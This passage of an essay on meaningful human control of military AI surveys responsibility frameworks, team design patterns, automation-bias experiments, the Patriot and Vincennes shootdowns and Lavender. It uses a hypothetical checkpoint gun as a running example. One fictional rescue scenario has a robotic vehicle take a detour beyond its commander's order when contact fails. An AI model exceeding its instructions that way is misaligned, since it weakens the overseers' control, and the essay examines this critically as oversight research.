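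Researchers disagree about whether the reasons a system responds to have to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) imagine a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the law of war, and gets the unlawful attack they wanted. They count this as meaningful human control, because the weapon did what the commander wanted and the commander is clearly to blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports the opposing view, that a system isn't under meaningful control if it responds only to whatever reasons the person in charge happens to have. The 2018 position seems more useful for design, because it separates a weapon that doesn't do what its commander wants from a commander who gives criminal orders, and these faults have different remedies. But under that position, a ministry can't offer human control as proof that a weapon is ethical.

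### Tracing

Drunk drivers may be incapable of controlling their cars when they crash, but people still hold them responsible, because the crash traces back to a decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to groups of people and machines. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand:

1. what the system can do and what effects it may have;
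2. that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

The same person has to understand a weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose that programmers know the limits but assume the weapon's use is the army's business, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though nobody misused it.

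The gate came close to this in the case of the family's car. The commander didn't know about the fault with loaded cars. The ministry official did, and had accepted a duty to pass on the developers' warning, but failed to do so. That official satisfies the condition if we read it literally. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing should ensure there are people able and motivated to prevent harm, and this official hardly seems motivated. Still, "at least one" is a weak requirement for a system that involves so many people.

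They also draw on earlier work by van den Hoven to argue that pilots have a duty to check beforehand whether they will be able to do what they may have to do, such as override the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Designers must make that check possible. At the gate, the operator could begin each shift by refusing a mock label to check that the gun stays locked and the barrier closes.

### Four properties for designers

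Engineers at Delft University of Technology found tracking and tracing too abstract to build from, so they worked with colleagues from philosophy and design to turn the two ideas into four properties (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021, *Meaningful human control*).

**An explicit moral domain.** The system has a moral operational design domain and a mechanism that keeps it inside that domain. Van Diggelen and colleagues apply this idea of a moral domain to Goalkeeper. Aircraft already have software that blocks commands that would take them outside safe limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that moral limits will stay blurred, so people have to judge when the system is crossing those limits.

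People and machines need matching representations of the task, each other's limits and who is in charge. A driver may believe the car is steering while the software treats the driver as in control. At the gate, an operator might think the gun is still locked because of fog, when the fog has cleared and the software has unlocked it.

**Ability and authority to match responsibility.** People should be responsible only for tasks they have the authority to perform, and should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform. In set notation, for each person:

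responsibilities ⊆ authority ⊆ ability

A manager who approves an AI's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates has final authority but little real control. An operator who may refuse any label but gets 4 seconds for a decision that takes 5 is in the same position. An army could easily satisfy the formula by making operators responsible for nothing, so a team also has to check that every duty is assigned to someone.

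**Links between human decisions and machine actions.** A forward link means that people who make a morally important decision know at the time that they are responsible for it. A backward link means that, after any outcome, others can readily identify the decisions that led to it. Together, these links require more than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge, because everyone who makes such a decision needs moral understanding. That requirement would have covered the silent official and the four people who each removed a second from the operator's time. A log provides only the backward link. The forward link requires someone to tell the person who moves a concrete block what the block is for.

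The properties came from structured brainstorming, with automated cars and hiring software as examples, so the paper doesn't show that systems built this way are safer. Driving researchers have since used the framework. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for instance, combines measurements of how people drive with their reports of how much control they had.

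### Control beforehand and control in the moment

People can keep control without acting just before the weapon does. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise during it. Choosing training examples is prior control, and taking over a drone's joystick is real-time control.

Prior control gives people time to think, but they must decide without knowing the exact circumstances. A commander writing rules on Monday can consult a lawyer and reconsider the decision overnight, but doesn't know that a bus will break down in front of the gate on Thursday. An operator with real-time control can see the bus but has only 8 seconds to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and reserving real-time control for late adjustments.

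A jammed link, a very fast attack or a swarm can make real-time supervision impossible. Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, add situations with more information than a person can process. In these cases only prior control is possible, and the people who exercise it have to foresee the moral and legal problems themselves.

Lawyers disagree about whether that is ever enough. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro argue that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures properly keep sufficient control even if nobody is involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that today's procedures provide it. Before releasing an autonomous weapon, a general would have to judge how accurate it is, whether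 it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could hack it, whether staff could switch it off at once, and how well its operators are trained. A procedure that requires the general to know all this does not make it likely that the general will.

Their answer seems right, and it makes the length of the delay important. A commander who sets a rule in the morning for a closed road that night has far less to foresee than one whose rule must hold for six months in a busy street.

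### Human takeover

A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines divide tasks and hand them over. Van Diggelen and colleagues draw the patterns as small diagrams in which a red block marks a morally sensitive task. Human figures carry a heart to show that emotion and intuition influence their decisions. The running example is an unarmed surveillance drone.

In human takeover, the machine does the routine work until a moral problem appears:

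1. The drone surveys an area by itself at low altitude, as the operation plan says.
2. A person watching notices that there are civilians below.
3. That person weighs a thorough search against the civilians' privacy.
4. They keep the drone low or send it higher.

The machine is meant to reduce the human's workload, but someone still has to watch for civilians. If the machine alerted a person only when it detected a sensitive situation, that person would have less to monitor but would get no alert about civilians the machine failed to detect.

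At the gate, the classifier monitors traffic and closes the barrier automatically. If a labelled car drives at the closed barrier, an operator takes over and decides whether to attack. On the strict setting there are five labels a day, or about one every five hours. The planned design gives operators 8 seconds to respond, and operators in the trials needed 5. But suppose the trial operators were expecting a car. Someone who has been sitting quietly since lunch might need 3 more seconds to turn to the right screen and grasp what is happening, which would use up the whole margin. If that took 4 seconds, the operator would run out of time even without making a mistake.

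One remedy is to start the handover earlier. Whenever the barrier closes, about 20 times a day, the system could sound a tone and show operators the street while keeping the gun locked. They would then get regular practice at looking.

### Rules set beforehand

Here the team splits the task in two. People make the moral decision during preparation, and the machine carries out the rest:

1. Before the flight, a person decides that the drone may not fly low over civilians.
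2. The drone surveys the area and keeps to that rule.

If people set a rule in advance that a drone must not fly low over civilians, the drone can follow it without supervision, even when its communications link is jammed. But this doesn't fully separate the human's task from the drone's, because the drone can obey the rule only if it can identify civilians. If it classifies farmers carrying spades as fighters, the rule won't stop it from flying low over them. The rule may also be wrong in a particular situation. If someone has buried a bomb beside a market, flying low over the civilians there might save their lives.

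For the gate, the commander sets the gun to hold fire if anyone is within 20 metres of the car, and to lock if fog hides the pavement. These rules work even while the operator is turning round, but they only restrain the gun, and without an automatic mode the decision to attack can't be left to a rule.

Several people can set such rules in turn. In a military operation, a commander plans, an officer briefs and soldiers carry out the plan, each making the orders more precise. At the gate, the ministry might require two operators, the commander might choose the threshold, and the shift leader might add that the hospital expects an ambulance at six. Their rules can conflict, so it helps to decide beforehand which ones take precedence. A safe convention lets people further down tighten a rule about firing but not loosen it. The shift leader can then lock the gun for the ambulance but can't reduce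 the 20 metres to 10.

### Both combined

The last pattern sets rules in advance and also keeps a person in control until the final moment. Van Diggelen and colleagues don't apply it to their drone, but they could. The drone would stay high over civilians by default. If it detected a possible buried bomb, it would send a request to a person, who could authorise one low pass. If nobody answered, it would stay high.

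At the gate, the combination works like this:

1. The ministry certifies the gun for use only with a working barrier and two operators.
2. The commander sets both thresholds and the 20-metre rule.
3. The classifier labels a car and closes the barrier, and an operator starts watching.
4. The car drives at the closed barrier. The operator looks at the car and the pavement, then selects the car or refuses.
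5. If the operator selects it, the gun tracks the car. It holds fire if anyone comes within 20 metres, and the operator can cancel until the shot.

The commander's rules narrow what the operator has to decide, and the operator can notice what the commander didn't foresee. This pattern suits the gate best, though the operator can still be too slow and a rule can still be wrong. The designers have to decide whether the rule or the operator prevails when they conflict. Frightened operators would override the 20-metre rule if they could, but without an override the gun can't fire even when a shot near one pedestrian would save a full bus.

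Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that last-moment control may also protect drone pilots from the distress of killing at long range. That is a guess, and a pilot who makes the final decision might just as easily feel more guilt.

They say each pattern can keep people in control only if the organisation meets certain conditions, such as warning people before a handover, and they consider those conditions poorly understood.

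### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

Van Diggelen and colleagues studied how soldiers would experience control in such a team by having eight of them walk through a mission on a treadmill in a virtual-reality laboratory. In the mission, terrorists threaten the fictional country of Maresland, and an explosion has hit a block of flats. One team looks for victims while another covertly searches for the attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots that can find their own way and recognise images, abilities such robots might have in about eight years. The mission includes robots out of sight, a partly autonomous house search and a lost radio link.

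Some of the soldiers said human control mattered, but not if it meant more work, such as approving many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing, and they found it hard to tell friend from foe. In a workshop a week later, they said robots should have a supporting role and people should remain responsible. They pointed out that a robot with its camera at 70 cm may miss things that a standing person would see.

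These comments are hard to satisfy together, because telling soldiers what an unseen robot is doing also adds to their workload. Van Diggelen and colleagues responded with new requirements to limit communication and to show where the robots are and what they are doing. They also saw the comments about workload as a reason to invest in prior control.

The study can't show that prior control works better. The researchers deliberately chose no team design pattern, so the soldiers had nothing to compare. The soldiers reported how much control they felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually had. Eight people are also too few to show how common an opinion is. Even if the eight were a random sample and all agreed on something, nearly a third of soldiers could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. Small studies are better at uncovering problems, such as the camera height.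 If 30% of soldiers would complain about something, there is about a 94% chance that at least one in a group of eight will have that complaint.

### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think control is the wrong aim. *Meaningful human command*, an April 2026 chapter by Adam Hepworth, Zena Assaad and colleagues, shares its main title with the 2023 work on advance control directives but builds on mission command. In this approach, which goes back to the Prussian army, commanders state an operation's purpose, its limits and the risk they accept, and subordinates work out how to achieve that purpose.

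Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision gives the enemy a radio link to jam, wastes the machine's speed and doesn't fit how armies treat capable subordinates. They illustrate the alternative with a fictional rescue:

1. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences keep helicopters away. The commander decides to send the soldier to hospital in a robotic vehicle.
2. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks a partly hidden one and puts concealment before speed.
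3. The commander orders the vehicle to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time.
4. A fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle sends a message, but the message doesn't get through.
5. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues see this as the initiative that mission command needs. The vehicle's choice was sensible, since waiting could have killed the soldier, but the order didn't cover what to do if nobody replied. A gun that couldn't reach its commander, by contrast, should hold fire. Any order to a machine therefore needs a rule for what to do when nobody replies, based on whether waiting or acting does more harm.

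The comparison with human subordinates is also incomplete. The chapter concedes that mutual trust doesn't carry over, because commanders can have confidence in a machine but it can't trust them back. Responsibility doesn't carry over either. A lieutenant who exceeds an order can explain why and take the blame, but when a vehicle does so, the commander has to answer for both the order and what the vehicle did beyond it. Hepworth and colleagues want to secure accountability at the level of the whole unit, where the problem of many hands begins.

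Part of the disagreement is about words. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require an operator at all. A commander who understands the vehicle, sets its limits and accepts the blame could satisfy both their tracking and tracing conditions. Command, as Hepworth and colleagues use the term, is largely control set in advance, with room for the machine to improvise. That suits a supply vehicle beyond radio range. It is of little use at the gate, where the operators are on the same base as the gun and nobody wants the gun to improvise.

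### Too vague, or without a purpose

Other critics doubt that people mean the same thing by control. For *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025), Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince interviewed twelve experts from philosophy, engineering, human factors and the military. They presented eight systems, from an ordinary car to the robot in *Terminator*, and asked how two of them were alike but different from a third. The experts produced 156 descriptions. The researchers grouped similar ones into categories, but no category included descriptions from all twelve experts. The average overlap between two experts was about 0.18, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets).

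Nobody has calculated this figure for comparable studies, so it may not be unusually low. The method also encourages variety, and two people can use different words without disagreeing. Participants often brought up the timing of control, and they rated the systems on it fairly consistently. They varied most on whether a machine was part of a team. This gives some support for designing around when people decide rather than whether the machine is a teammate.

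*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* argues that the concept doesn't yet give explicit enough guidance for safety-critical systems. The UN's group of experts has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is hardly more exact. Boardman and McNeish present six dimensions from NATO research: freedom of choice, ability to affect the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. The sample requirements still contain blanks such as "[sufficient time]". Leaving blanks is a fair way to handle vagueness, since no general definition could include the 8 seconds that this particular street allows, but it does harm when a team doesn't fill them in.

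Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, thinks people ask who should control a system, and when, before they have said why humans should control it. Davidovic identifies five purposes for human control, each of which puts the human in a different place.

| Purpose | Where the human belongs | At the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever tests show the best results | An operator watches the pavement, if trials show that this prevents errors |
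| Responsibility and accountability | At various stages, as long as the assignment is clear | A named commander answers for the threshold |
| Morality and dignity | At the last step before the killing | An operator selects every car |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Among the people affected | Residents can challenge the position of the barrier |
| Institutional stability | Wherever a human presence inspires trust | A guard stands where drivers can see them |

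The purposes can conflict. If trials showed that operators made the gate's decisions less accurate, giving them the final word would make the gate less safe but would still be necessary to respect human dignity. A team that has written only "meaningful human control" in its requirements won't notice that it has to choose between them. For the gate, preventing deaths should come first, and the operator's role should depend mainly on what the operator can see that the machine can't.

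Institutional stability differs from the other reasons for human control because the mere appearance of control can serve it. Davidovic leaves open whether that is a good reason to involve a person. For a weapon it is a bad one, because a guard who reassures drivers but can't stop the gun is deceiving them.

### How a bad division shows

A surprise takeover is one clear sign that tasks are badly divided. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway that suddenly hands a difficult situation to its driver, who becomes a moral crumple zone. At the gate, a supervisor can compare how operators perform in expected and unexpected drills. If they decide in 5 seconds when warned and 9 when not, they can't take over in practice, even if the manual says they can. Telling them to be more alert won't fix this for long. The base has to alert them earlier, slow the cars down or lock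 the gun.

Approval without the power to refuse is harder to spot, because everything seems to be in order. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* observes that people can stay technically in the loop, or legally liable, without being able to steer the system. A few questions help to expose this problem. Does the outcome change if the operator says no? Does the gun fire if the operator hasn't answered when the time runs out? Does a refusal need a superior's permission when an approval doesn't?

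Hardly any labelled car carries a bomb, so operators who judge well should refuse almost every attack. If the log shows several attacks a month, or approvals that took less time than a glance at the pavement, the operators are confirming labels rather than making decisions.

A ministry that can't repair this should lock the gun and rely on the barrier. Dropping the approval step and admitting that the machine decides would at least spare the operators the blame, but the gun would then select its own targets, which the designers have already ruled out for this street.

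## Giving people the time and information to judge

When operators approve labels without looking, their working conditions are often the cause. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI can turn hours of work into seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him and gives an example from the US Army. With the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data and speeds up targeting, 20 people did work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

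Cooper's two claims are compatible, but the second makes the first less reassuring. The 1,980 people the army no longer needs probably included some who would have noticed a mistake. Whoever makes the final decision now reviews more targets, has less time for each, and relies on the software for most of the information about them.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 car in 10,000 at the gate carries a bomb. This is a heavier attack than in the earlier figures, and the classifier is better too: it labels 99% of car bombs and only 1% of innocent cars. A million cars, or 1,000 days of traffic, would give these results:

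| | Labelled | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car bombs | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent cars | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

There are about 100 false alarms for each true one, so a labelled car has roughly a 1% chance of carrying a bomb. People often expect 99% because they confuse the share of car bombs that get labelled with the share of labelled cars that carry bombs. Catching every bomb would hardly change the result, since almost all the labels go to cars without bombs, which are far more numerous.

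The gate would produce about ten labels a day. An operator who works a third of the shifts would see about three false alarms a day and one real bomb a month. An operator who refused every attack would be right about 99% of the time. After a long run of false alarms, operators may learn to dismiss labels, and a commander who has heard only that the classifier is "99% accurate" may wonder why they keep refusing.

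### How much ten seconds allow

At 50 km/h a car covers 200 metres in about 14 seconds. If the camera detects the car at that distance, the operator has about 10 seconds to decide, after subtracting, as before, the time the system needs for its own work and the time the car takes to cover the last 30 metres.

The operator has 10 seconds, which is twice as long as a careful look takes. But if two labelled cars arrive together, the operator has only 5 seconds for each, and if three arrive, there isn't enough time. A call to the guard at the barrier might take 6 seconds, which leaves too little time for a careful look afterwards. If an attacker drives at 80 km/h, the operator has under 6 seconds in total.

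The operator can do only one thing carefully, so the designers have to decide what that should be and give the operator a screen that supports it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Two Patriot accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how badly even a trained crew can misjudge when it lacks time or information.

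On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. Britain's board of inquiry found several causes:

- The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world.
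- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, probably had a fault.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.
- Training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, and not on spotting false alarms.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed the rules for self-defence. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

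On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the system was showing an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. Crews had been keeping their launchers on standby since the loss of the Tornado. An officer ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired.

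In Kuwait, people decided to fire, but nearly everything they knew came from the system whose judgement they were supposed to check. Near Karbala, a person gave an order without realising it would launch a missile. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to automated settings.

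The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust it. It also noted that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, roughly 4,000 for each enemy ballistic missile. As in the gate example, the many harmless cases made even a very rare error likely to happen eventually, here by hitting a friendly aircraft.

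Waiting was risky, though. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and many people feared that Iraq would use chemical warheads. An army that expects dozens of missiles at once has good reason to automate. The mistake was to keep the same settings and training when the sky was full of friendly aircraft and missiles came one or two at a time.

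### Following a machine that guesses

Automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice from a machine (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). An operator at the gate commits the first error by firing on a bread van that the machine has wrongly labelled a threat, and the second by ignoring a car with wires hanging from its boot because the machine hasn't labelled it. Most experiments measure only errors of commission.

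Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran one of the starkest. Participants played the operator of an armed drone in 12 rounds, each of which went like this:

1. Eight grey images flashed past for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians.
2. One image came back without its symbol. The participant said whether it had shown enemies or civilians, and how confident they were.
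3. A robot agreed or disagreed. Its answer was random, which the participant didn't know.
4. The participant answered again, then fired a missile or withdrew.

The first experiment had 135 participants, who met the robot in person or on a screen. When it disagreed with them, they changed their identification 58% of the time. Their accuracy started at 72% and fell to 54% in the rounds where the robot disagreed. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, they changed their answer 67% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Decisions about whether to fire changed at similar rates.

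The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Making it less humanlike barely helped. People still deferred 65% of the time to a machine that showed its answer only in a text box.

However, the task made deference fairly reasonable. Participants had to rely on a fading memory because they couldn't look at the evidence again, and they never learned whether they had been right. They therefore had no way to discover that the adviser was guessing. Holbrook and colleagues also note that the task doesn't resemble real target identification and that the participants weren't soldiers. The result is best read as a warning about operators who can't check what the machine tells them.

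Being able to look at the evidence isn't always enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
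|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Ten good suggestions are very few compared with the months of good performance an operator might see from a weapon.

### Nine countries and one military academy

Horowitz and Kahn tested a military task on a much larger group, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received correct or incorrect advice from a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of rounds, and more often when the task was harder.

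The estimated chance that people would change their answer after an algorithm's advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The differences are modest, and switching wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the pattern may be different now.

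*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the public. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was correct. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also took quality into account, switching nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

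This is encouraging for training, but it doesn't prove that training made the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the general public's 52%, and took part three years later. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but that can't account for every difference between future officers and the public.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that distrust of algorithms was more common than automation bias. That conclusion seems doubtful. They say the analysis covers only advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the results cover 516, which is nearly all of them. The 45% therefore probably includes many people whose correct first answer the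 algorithm confirmed.

Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the system, especially when many civilians might die, Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). More detailed information removed the difference.

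Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits. An experiment can't easily reproduce the conditions of a reviewer who is on the three-hundredth name of the week, or whose superior keeps asking for more targets. More approvals are also an improvement only if the system is right.

These studies suggest that people defer to machines most when they can't check the advice, or when a good record has persuaded them that they don't need to. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, on medical education, likewise reports that deference grows as advice becomes harder to verify. Asking operators whether they trust the system won't reveal whether they defer to it too much. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less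 than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

### Moral advice

Machines can also influence what people think is right. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with an adviser for three months, 41 with a robot and 21 with a person. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which sparing soldiers would mean more civilian deaths but fewer deaths in total. They chose among five options, from saving all the civilians to saving all the soldiers.

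After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive (49% and 48%). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, and about half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their minds only because they were asked again. Still, many followed whichever consideration they had heard last. A screen at the gate that shows only the danger to the base will probably push operators towards firing, even if every word on it is true. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values at the same time, which at the gate means showing the bus queue as prominently as the car.

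### Explanations that nobody has time to read

An obvious remedy is to have the machine explain itself. van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tried this with seven health professionals in a simulated pandemic. The participants had to send patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, while beds ran out and untreated patients got worse. They worked with a software agent under three team design patterns:

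- The agent advised and the human decided.
- The agent took the routine patients and passed the morally difficult ones to the human.
- The agent decided everything according to values the human had stated beforehand, and the human watched.

The agent explained its advice or decisions in each case, but participants mostly didn't use the explanations. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". When the agent only advised, many participants took disagreement as a sign that they should change their minds, because they assumed the advice reflected what other doctors would do, when it actually came from the answers of ten people with no medical expertise.

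Participants also felt slightly less responsible for the patients when the agent handled some of them itself (4.2 on a five-point scale, against 4.6 when it only advised). All seven participants were uncomfortable watching an agent they couldn't overrule. These differences are only suggestive, because the sample was small and everyone tried the designs in the same order. But the study does identify the practical problem that people have the least time for explanations when they most need them.

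Longer explanations can make this worse. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, describe "explanation fatigue", in which people who receive too much information default to accepting the machine's answer. The Israeli result suggests the opposite, but it concerned decisions about targets on a list, where people may have minutes to read. At the gate, explanations belong in training and in the review after an incident. During an attack, an operator can use little more than an outline around the part of the car that triggered the label.

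### What the screen leaves out

A display can mislead people even when the data behind it are correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner.

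The US Navy's inquiry found that the system had recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. The display gave the altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators under great stress had to compare readings in their heads. An arrow showing the direction of change might have helped more than greater trust in the system.

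The gate's operators have a similar problem if the screen zooms in on the labelled car. They can see its sagging boot clearly, but not the pavement. A wide view makes the car smaller but includes its surroundings, which only the operator is there to judge.

Some critics worry that people who kill from a distance become morally detached, because they see shapes on a screen instead of human beings. But some drone crews who watch the same people for days become attached to them. Distance can also help, since an operator indoors has less reason to panic. The information on the screen may matter more than the distance. A red box marked "threat" over a vehicle hides the driver, while a clear picture might show a woman turning round to talk to a child.

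Vividly reminding people what is at stake doesn't guarantee that they will judge independently. Holbrook and colleagues warned participants that mistakes could kill children, and participants were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. However, they still gave way in most cases to a robot that was only guessing. Even operators who care deeply about the people they might harm need a way to check whether the label is wrong.

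### Lavender

The best-known dispute about human approval concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It made these claims:

- Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
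- In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.
- The army approved wide use of the list after a check of a sample found it about 90% accurate.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.
- For a junior militant, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

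The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must independently examine each target and check that an attack would comply with international law.

Outsiders still can't settle this. War on the Rocks calls the reporting "politically contested". Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, responsibility moves up the chain of command but doesn't shrink, because a commander who accepts lower confidence accepts more mistaken deaths. Records of how long analysts spent on each name,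 and how often they rejected one, would show which account is right, but they aren't public.

The arithmetic shows what the dispute about time amounts to:

| Time per name | Hours for 37,000 names | With 20 reviewers working 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | About 206 | Just over 1 day |
| 10 minutes | About 6,167 | About 39 days |

Ten-minute reviews would take thirty times as long as 20-second ones, but an army could staff them, since a hundred reviewers would finish in eight days. If officers really had only 20 seconds, the shortage came from decisions about staffing and pace, whereas the guards at the gate were short of time because a car was approaching.

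More time would help only if reviewers used it to check relevant information. If 10% of the names on the list were wrong, 3,700 people were there by mistake. Checking only that a target is a man would catch any women among them but would miss all the men. Even with ten minutes, a reviewer who had only Lavender's own data might do little better.

Shereshevsky worries more about what happens if every target is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on enemy fighters but doesn't require them, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they couldn't find or attack them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, over 180 times as many. Even perfect review of each target would not prevent the destruction caused by attacking them all.

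### Showing doubt

The simplest change at the gate is to replace the word "threat" with a statement of how often such labels are right, but designers have to be careful about which number they use. Suppose engineers trained the classifier on equal numbers of car bombs and innocent cars. Among the training examples, 99 of every 100 cars that score 99% might really be bombs. On a street where innocent cars outnumber bombs by 9,999 to 1, a car with the same score has only about a 1% chance of being a bomb, so displaying "99%" will badly mislead the operator even though the program is working correctly.

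"About 1 in 100 cars like this carries a bomb" is better, but it has drawbacks. The figure depends on how often attackers come, which nobody knows exactly and which can change overnight. Operators who read "1 in 100" ten times a day may also stop taking labels seriously.

Showing alternatives is another way to express doubt. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's two most likely answers on questions where the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the model's first answer was right, but by 5 points when it was wrong, a gain that could easily be due to chance. So a second option doesn't reliably help people when the first is wrong. Showing an operator "car bomb or overloaded family car" would remind them of the most likely mistake, but wouldn't help them tell which vehicle they were looking at.

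### Requiring independent evidence

Evidence that doesn't come from the classifier helps more. Suppose 90% of bombers drive at the closed barrier, but only 1 in 1,000 innocent drivers does. Of the labelled cars in the table, about 89 of the 99 carrying bombs would drive at the barrier, as would about 10 of the 9,999 innocent ones. A labelled car that drives at the barrier would have a 90% chance of carrying a bomb, up from 1%.

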